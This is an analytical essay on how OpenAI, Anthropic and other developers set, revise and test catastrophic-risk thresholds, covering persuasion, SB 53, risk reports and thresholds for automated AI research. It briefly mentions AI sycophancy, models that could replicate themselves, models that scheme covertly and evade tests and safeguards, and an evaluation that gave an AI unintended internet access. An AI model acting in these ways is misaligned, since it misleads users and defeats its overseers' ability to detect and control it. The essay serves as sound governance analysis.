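| Capability | December 2023 | April 2025 | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked, with four levels | Outside the framework | It doesn't fit the criteria, and many of the problems need solutions across society |
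| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked alongside chemical and biological ones | Research Category | Nobody can study nuclear weapons fully without classified information, and the materials are hard to get |
| Autonomous replication (a model keeping itself running and making copies without human help) | Tracked under "model autonomy" | Research Category | The threat models are not mature enough |

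Staff work on threat models and tests for Research Categories, but they have to measure capabilities before each major release only for Tracked Categories.

OpenAI's nuclear decision rests on two arguments. The first, that would-be bomb makers struggle to get fissile material, is a reason to think the danger is small. The second, that relevant information is classified, only explains why OpenAI can't tell how large the danger is. NIST's warning that failing to measure a risk doesn't make it low applies to this second argument. In practice the change may matter little, because OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk weapons questions and tests whether they do. Mowshowitz accepted the change because he considers biological weapons by far the greatest threat of the four.

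He objected much more to demoting autonomous replication. Research published that week suggested that models were close to being able to replicate themselves, and he called defending only against dangers one can describe in detail a doomed approach. OpenAI had also dropped a safeguard against this problem, its 2023 promise to search continuously for "unknown unknowns", meaning kinds of catastrophe not yet on its list. The 2025 version of its framework instead has a general risk assessment that draws on outside experts, and a promise to revise the list when OpenAI learns something significant. That is a weaker commitment, because a company that isn't specifically looking for new dangers is likely to learn about them later.

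### The decision on persuasion

The 2023 framework had graded persuasion by comparing a model with human persuaders:

- Low: a poor-quality article
- Medium: a typical opinion piece, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person
- High: a "country-wide change agent"
- Critical: a persuader who could get almost anyone to act against their own interest.

OpenAI would release only models that scored Medium or below with safeguards in place, so it would have had to delay a model that could sway a whole country. OpenAI noted that Medium persuasion would help with typical scams, which made it relevant to fraud against strangers (Harm B) as well.

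In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) did not include persuasion even as a Research Category. OpenAI would instead address it through the Model Spec (its rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would stop assessing models for this risk before release and rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used the models afterwards.

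OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion fails. Mowshowitz concluded that only the fifth could exclude it, and objected that mass persuasion might be impossible to undo because the people persuaded would not want to undo it. But OpenAI's explanation mentions "a specific definition of severe harms", which suggests that severity mattered too. Propaganda kills thousands of people only through another event, such as a war or a refusal to take vaccines, and those events also have other causes. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of a cyberattack on a hospital.

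The practical defence of OpenAI's decision is that nobody knows how to test for persuasion risk. An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and more amorphous than help with weapons or hacking. To find out whether a model matches the persuasiveness of a country-wide change agent, testers would more or less have to deploy it across a country. They can measure how far one conversation shifts one person's opinion, but an election involves millions of conversations and opponents who respond.

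Persuasion can also do good. Goldman and Kahn cite research in which chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories. But knowledge of biology and computer security is useful too, and OpenAI tracks both, so persuasion's benefits are a poor reason for dropping the category.

Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other research organisations, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision "ignores context", since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people living under authoritarian governments. If she is right, comparing a model with an average persuader is not enough. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue, but the article quotes no evidence for that. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought it would be a troubling trend if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their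 systems came closer to posing it.

Nine days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI began rolling out the sycophantic update to ChatGPT. The old persuasion tests might well have missed the problem, because they dealt with a model's ability to change people's minds, while a sycophantic model tells people they are already right. Both the old and new frameworks cover only part of the influence a chatbot can have.

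OpenAI does test for many harms outside its Preparedness Framework. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety test results on self-harm, requests to commit fraud, and teenagers' emotional reliance on the model. Astra scored better than its predecessor on all six sets of tests for users under 18. But these tests use deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI cautions that they don't show how often problems occur in ordinary use. The framework also sets no level of emotional reliance at which OpenAI must stop a release. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to block launches over a model's behaviour, which partly fills that gap but leaves more to judgement than a threshold would.

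### How European rules brought manipulation back

While OpenAI was dropping persuasion, the European Union (EU) was negotiating its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A draft from that spring made testing for disinformation risks optional, and Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament objected. The final code of July 2025 requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also requires them to look for other large-scale risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

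In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet this code and a Californian law. It covers the same four risks and describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. This is much of what OpenAI had removed 13 months earlier.

OpenAI covers manipulation in less detail than the other risks. For weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, it sets out three tiers of capability with examples and says it estimates the probability and severity of harm. It sets out no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory" because the field is so new.

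That explanation isn't wholly convincing. OpenAI also describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, but it published them anyway. A rough scale for persuasion was evidently possible, because OpenAI had published one with four levels in 2023, while admitting that its levels for every category were speculative.

OpenAI's other, better argument is that monitoring after release will often work better against manipulation than testing the model beforehand. An influence operation may consist of thousands of harmless-looking posts, and the company is more likely to spot it in patterns across accounts than in any one answer. Diffuse harms generally need this kind of measurement. But monitoring also needs a threshold for action, such as the number of people a campaign has reached, and the document gives none for manipulation.

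The European code put manipulation back on a list, which obliges OpenAI to keep working on it and lets regulators ask about it, but this has not yet produced a public threshold. When it released the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" that framework, but the changes it described concern monitoring, security and model training, not persuasion. By early December 2026, it had apparently not published a third version.

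### More than 50 deaths in a single incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI follows the law's definition of that risk closely. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident".

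The law itself counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

These numbers are far lower than those in the Preparedness Framework. An attack that killed 60 people would count under the law but fall well short of OpenAI's "thousands". However, the words "single incident" could exclude harm spread across many small events. If an AI medical assistant recommended the same wrong dose to 5,000 people, and they died at home over the course of a year, each death would arguably be a separate incident with one victim. If criminals used an assistant to steal $1,000 from each of 2 million people, the total would be $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold.

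Harm D would be excluded even if it were a hundred times larger and cost users $2 billion a year, because the loss would be spread over countless decisions without any identifiable incident. Election interference is also hard to classify as an incident, since a persuasion campaign has no obvious moment at which the damage happens. OpenAI can include manipulation because it lists the 50-death test as one example of systemic risk, whereas the law uses its version of the test as the definition.

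Lawmakers had a sensible reason to limit the definition to a "single incident". If a chatbot with 800 million users had a fault that contributed to the death of one user in 10 million each year, it would contribute to 80 deaths a year. Without the limit, this very low rate would be enough to exceed the numerical threshold, and almost any product used on that scale could exceed it too. Other laws, such as consumer protection and negligence law, already deal with harms that happen to one person at a time.

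Developers could also count harms together only when they share a cause. Some insurance policies do this for defective products with a "batch clause", which treats all the injuries from one defect as a single occurrence. Under a similar rule, the 5,000 people who received the same wrong dose would count together, but unrelated deaths among the chatbot's users would not. The rule would help less with Harm D, because developers can't count injuries that nobody has noticed.

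### Where other developers draw the line

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, leaves some risks out of its framework because it considers the methods for assessing them immature. The same kind of deferral removed health benefits from the American turbine rule. Immature methods are a good reason to distrust a particular test score, but a company waiting for better methods still needs a rule for handling those risks in the meantime.

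OpenAI was unusual in tracking persuasion. Mowshowitz had praised the 2023 version of its framework for including it because similar frameworks at other labs did not. Microsoft's first framework, from February 2025, concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. Microsoft issued a new one in February 2026.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction to OpenAI. In September 2025, it added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3 of its framework (since updated to 3.1). A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe harm. Testers will argue about what counts as "substantially", but OpenAI's bioweapons threshold depends on whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help in making a weapon, and testers would argue about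 that word too.

Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, without a minimum number of deaths or dollars. A harm that builds up over years, or that kills people one at a time, can therefore qualify if it is bad enough. But Anthropic decides what is bad enough, and an outsider would find it much harder to show that Anthropic had misapplied the word than to check whether an attack killed more than 50 people.

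### Whether a short list protects the worst risks

OpenAI defends its high bar by saying it wants the most severe risks to receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude". This argument has some merit. If the Safety Advisory Group has 60 hours to review a release, it can spend 20 hours on each of three dangers but only four on each of 15. Common problems also tend to take attention from rare ones, as the outages did on the risk matrix, so a committee that had to discuss every complaint about ChatGPT's tone might not have time for bioweapons.

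This argument supports a minimum level of severity, but not a requirement that risks be measurable, since some of the worst risks may also be among the hardest to test. If OpenAI had chosen its list by severity alone, there would have been a strong case for keeping nuclear weapons on it. The separate argument for measurability is that a threshold is useless if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. That is true, but a company can assign staff to a danger, pay for research and restrict a product before it has a threshold.

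OpenAI's Research Categories give staff a reason to work on severe risks that the company can't yet measure well, without taking up the committee's time at every release. OpenAI could easily have put persuasion there. Leaving it out altogether did little to keep attention on bioweapons, especially as OpenAI says it still studies persuasion elsewhere.

Slow harms would need a different kind of list, because the evidence about them comes from people and not from the model. For loss of skill, a developer could work with a few hospitals that test their doctors without AI each year, and agree in advance to change the product if the doctors' performance fell by a set amount. The results would come too late to delay any particular release, but they might come while some doctors could still teach the skill.

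## What developers do when a threshold cannot be measured

Testing doctors every year would protect their skills only if the developer had decided in advance how large a decline would make it change the product. AI developers rarely commit to such a precise threshold, even for dangers they already test for.

### What twelve frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, in a review published by SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. This was one of 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall, Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

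| Part of risk management | Median score | Score for combining the best practices of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

A developer that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median, so most developers could improve a great deal by adopting existing practices. But for analysing and evaluating risks, which includes setting tolerances and thresholds, even the best practices combined would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to do this well for AI.

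Most of the twelve developers scored near zero on committing to look for unidentified kinds of risk. For serious steps such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and often left unclear who would make the final decision. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

The grades cover only what developers wrote down, and a developer might take precautions it never documented or ignore the ones it did. The researchers also checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Their standard comes from the framework by Campos and colleagues, whose lead author also worked on the review. It favours numerical tolerances, so a developer with a good reason to avoid numbers would still lose marks. Some of the scores are out of date because Microsoft and Anthropic issued new frameworks in February 2026.

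The law may encourage vagueness. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. A company that promises its filters will stop 95% of test requests has plainly broken that promise if they stop only 94%, but a regulator would struggle to show that a company had broken a promise to use "appropriate" filters.

### Anthropic's fixed levels

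Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model reached a certain level of ability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

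Anthropic couldn't launch without the safeguards, and it says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). It activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025.

Anthropic also changed its rules as models approached the thresholds. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company stopped specifying its tests in advance, because fixed tests might miss new dangers or raise false alarms. Staff would instead have to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. The same revision made the ability to replicate autonomously a "checkpoint", which called for more testing but no longer automatically triggered stronger safeguards. In May 2025, the month the stricter safeguards took effect, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against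 sophisticated insiders.

The reason given for this last change was that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the filters. That may well be right, but a company that revises a rule just before it has to comply should expect suspicion. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from backsliding unless the company explains each change. Anthropic, at least, does explain its changes.

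### Tests that stopped being informative

A fixed threshold requires a test that shows which side of it a model is on. By early 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high either, a situation Anthropic calls the "zone of ambiguity".

An invented example shows how a test gets into this zone. Suppose that 99% of models able to help a novice make a weapon would pass a quiz on laboratory methods, and so would 80% of models unable to help. Experts start by thinking it equally likely that a new model is dangerous or harmless. If it fails, the probability that it is dangerous drops to

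0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20) ≈ 5%.

If it passes, the probability rises only to

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.80) ≈ 55%.

The quiz helped clear weak models, but it is nearly useless for judging strong ones. Anthropic looked for better evidence by supporting a large study in a real laboratory. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the work is finished.

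Testing whether a model could automate AI research was similarly difficult. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for this capability, but said that ruling it out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. It blamed the ambiguous tests, slow action by governments, and the difficulty of the safeguards that the later levels would require. A report by the research organisation RAND had described the highest standard of security for AI models as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the later levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

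The third version therefore has two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the second list, a developer whose AI could dramatically speed up research should make a strong argument that not even its most privileged employees, including its chief executive, could use the AI to cause a catastrophe. Under the first, Anthropic plans to keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and use AI to search them for threats. This monitoring is useful, but a developer could do all of it and still be unable to make the strong argument.

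### Goals with dates and grades

The new policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals on which Anthropic publicly grades its own progress. Anthropic wants to use the Roadmap to secure staff and money for work that can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities." The interviewed ethics staff described the same conflict, and some of them wanted something close to the Roadmap, whose dated public goals work much like key performance indicators (KPIs).

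One goal concerned red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic already paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways round a model's filters. In February 2026 it set a deadline of 1 January 2027 to develop an internal method that could find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all those outsiders combined. Staff built an automated system and compared it with bounty programmes that ran from April to September. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished the work on 6 October.

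Anthropic could have publicly missed this goal, unlike a promise of "appropriate" testing. But the goal compares the internal system with the outsiders, not with the total number of jailbreaks. Suppose 200 exist, the outsiders find 30 and the system finds 40. Anthropic meets the goal with at least 130 still undiscovered. The goal is also open to Goodhart's law, because Anthropic could make it easier to meet by paying smaller bounties, though nothing suggests that it did.

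Some of the goals measured activity more than safety. One early goal was to launch ambitious research projects on security, which Anthropic had done by April 2026. Anthropic then set more detailed goals for the projects themselves. This was the right response, because a project that has started may still fail.

Anthropic describes the goals in its Roadmap as public targets rather than "hard commitments", and missing one doesn't stop a launch. This makes the Roadmap weaker than the old if-then rules were as written, although it covers work those rules left undefined.

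### An argument in place of a pass mark

The other new requirement is a Risk Report every three to six months. In it Anthropic has to describe each threat, the evidence about its models, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case about misaligned models (ones that act against their developers' intentions) in eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to scheme without leaving traces. Later claims are that serious misalignment probably hasn't gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if it had.

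Numbering the claims lets a critic point to the one that fails and ask what else fails with it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has hidden misalignment and a 20% chance that the safeguards would miss the resulting harm. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 2%. But a misaligned model that was very good at hiding could defeat both the tests and the safeguards. If the chance of such a model is 5%, the chance of both failures is at least 5%. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic accepts that many of its claims would fail if the first were false.

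He was sceptical of Risk Reports but now thinks he was wrong, because Anthropic has disclosed alarming things it could have kept quiet, including an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. No capability threshold would have required anyone to publish that. He still finds much of the reasoning weak. Part of it relies on Anthropic noticing misbehaviour in its logs, yet the company only noticed after events at OpenAI prompted a review that one evaluation had given an AI unintended internet access 141,006 times. He also complains that Anthropic sometimes concedes a version of his objection without changing its conclusion.

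METR (2026), the outside evaluator that compiled the list of agent incidents, reviewed the February edition and found more basic faults. Anthropic had cited a survey of how staff used its models to argue that they were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR judged the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected it based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

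A written argument preserves details that a score discards. If Anthropic had published only a "low" rating, METR could not have criticised the survey or found that an answer was missing. But METR published its review in May, about three months after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, so the faults it found could not have affected the decision to release the model. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, judge whether each report is adequate. Unless they have said beforehand what finding would make them delay a model, they can accept any number of a reviewer's criticisms and still release it.

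The format also provides little information about harms outside the listed threats. The August report covers misalignment, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz thinks it odd that cyberattacks are not among the core threats. Anthropic deals with less severe harms through its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society. If a company's assistant led users to make slightly worse decisions (Harm D), even a long and candid report on catastrophic risk would not mention it.

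### A factor of 1.97

Anthropic did keep one numerical threshold. It considers AI research automated if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's own example, computing power and efficiency each normally improve threefold a year, for a ninefold gain. At double speed the gain would be

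9 × 9 = 81-fold.

Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. The July version clarifies that progress must be speeding up. Suppose the pace of progress would have halved without AI tools, and the tools restore it to its old level. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but the threshold isn't met because nothing suggests that progress is about to accelerate out of control. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic introduced it a week before 15 July, the cutoff for the August report's coverage of its models.

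In that report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR had seen the private version of the report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. With a ninefold baseline, that is a 76-fold gain, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough for that difference to matter. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

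Outsiders can't settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, since a full account of how to speed up AI research could be dangerous. But readers still have to take METR's word that this evidence exists and has several plausible interpretations.

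On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on its current models. Zinner found the declaration in an amendment to the company's share-offering documents, in a list for investors of things that could hurt the share price, but found no separate announcement on the company's policy page or in its newsroom.

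Relying on forecasts makes sense here, because by the time test results show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. But the declaration had few obvious consequences. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the threshold, but the company had said the day before that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not cross it. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as current on 2 December.

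Mowshowitz expects this kind of flexibility from every leading developer. He thinks a company will change or ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and will act anyway if a model is obviously dangerous without crossing one. He would prefer companies to honour thresholds even when doing so seems silly, because a commitment is meant to bind people who later find reasons to break it.

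The second half of his prediction has some support. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next frontier model by six weeks to develop stronger protections, including against unauthorised hacking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay if safety progress by January doesn't satisfy him. The policy allowed Anthropic to delay but set no level of progress that would count as satisfactory. Anthropic used its discretion cautiously this time, but an outsider could not have predicted that from reading the policy in October.

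### When a rival is less careful

Anthropic gave up its unconditional promises mainly because of competition. It argues that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its replacement promises are conditional and mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
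|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close. | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can show strong safeguards. | To match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

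None of these covers a close rival with weak safeguards, which is when developers are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. If it goes ahead mainly because rivals' models are just as risky, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also publish an analysis comparing its safeguards with its competitors'.

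Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Such a clause can be defensible for misuse. If criminals can already get all the help they need from a rival's model, removing the filters from a second one gives them little more. The reasoning fails for harm that comes from a model's own behaviour. Suppose five developers each run a model with a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of causing a disaster, and removing certain safeguards would raise that to 10 in 10,000. With all the safeguards in place, the total risk is about 5 in 10,000. The first developer to remove them nearly triples the total, to 14. If the others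 follow, the last one raises it from 41 to 50. Each developer adds 9 in 10,000, but the last can describe its increase as only 22%. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken everyone's standards in this way.

Competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. This is one executive's account of his own strategy, but the mechanism is believable because skilled researchers are scarce and companies notice losing them. It works only for practices that recruits can see and care about, so it probably favours a published pause over a better way of counting near misses.

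### Acting without proof

A company can also decide in advance what to do when its tests are inconclusive. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of testing Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Before confirming the rating, the company paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

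Under this approach, uncertainty is a reason for caution. Anthropic had done much the same for biological weapons, adopting the stricter safeguards in 2025 without being sure that its models needed them. For automated research, however, its policy counts the threshold as met only if Anthropic determines that it is. Because this shifts the burden of proof, METR's finding that a crossing by July was plausible would have been enough under a "cannot rule out" rule but is not enough under Anthropic's policy.

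Cost may explain part of the difference. Anthropic says its biological safeguards came at a reasonable cost, and OpenAI released Astra less than a month after its announcement. But slowing the use of AI in research would affect almost everything a developer does.

Cyberattacks are also unusually easy to test. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Testers can have a model attack a copy of a real system and see whether the attack works, but nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a pandemic.

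The rule's weakness is that good models eventually pass every easy test. A company that can never rule anything out must then either keep its strictest safeguards permanently or start making exceptions. The rule also requires a threshold, and OpenAI has none for emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

### One number for the whole industry

Amodei wants legislation to slow the development of the most capable AI, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI. Any such limit needs a metric, and perplexity is one possibility.

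Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Testers show the model a passage, one word or piece of a word at a time, and record the probability p that it gave to whatever came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. If the probability is 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and models that predict text better have generally been more capable.

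This number is attractive because it is easy to calculate and doesn't depend on a list of dangers. Most safety frameworks do badly at finding unknown risks, and a limit on general ability could slow a model's development before anyone had worked out what the model might do wrong. It could also reduce the competitive pressure that led Anthropic to make its promises conditional, if everyone accepted the limit and somebody could check that they kept to it.

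Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes models capable. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks such as fixing a program. Two models could predict text equally well even though only one could break into a company's network. A limit on perplexity could therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning, since they could keep making their models more capable that way without reaching the limit.

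Perplexity is also easy to game. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2. If its developer flattens the probabilities so that the correct word gets 1/4 but still ranks first, perplexity rises to 4 and the model looks much weaker. But its answers stay the same if it always picks its top-ranked word.

An inspector who could examine the model directly would probably catch that trick. The shift to reinforcement learning is harder to prevent because it would break no rule. A better agreement might use perplexity as only one of several triggers, alongside tests of hacking and research ability. If any one of them were met, the developer would have to stop and present its safeguards. Outsiders would then have to judge those safeguards from a written argument, with access to the evidence and the power to keep the model on hold until they were satisfied.
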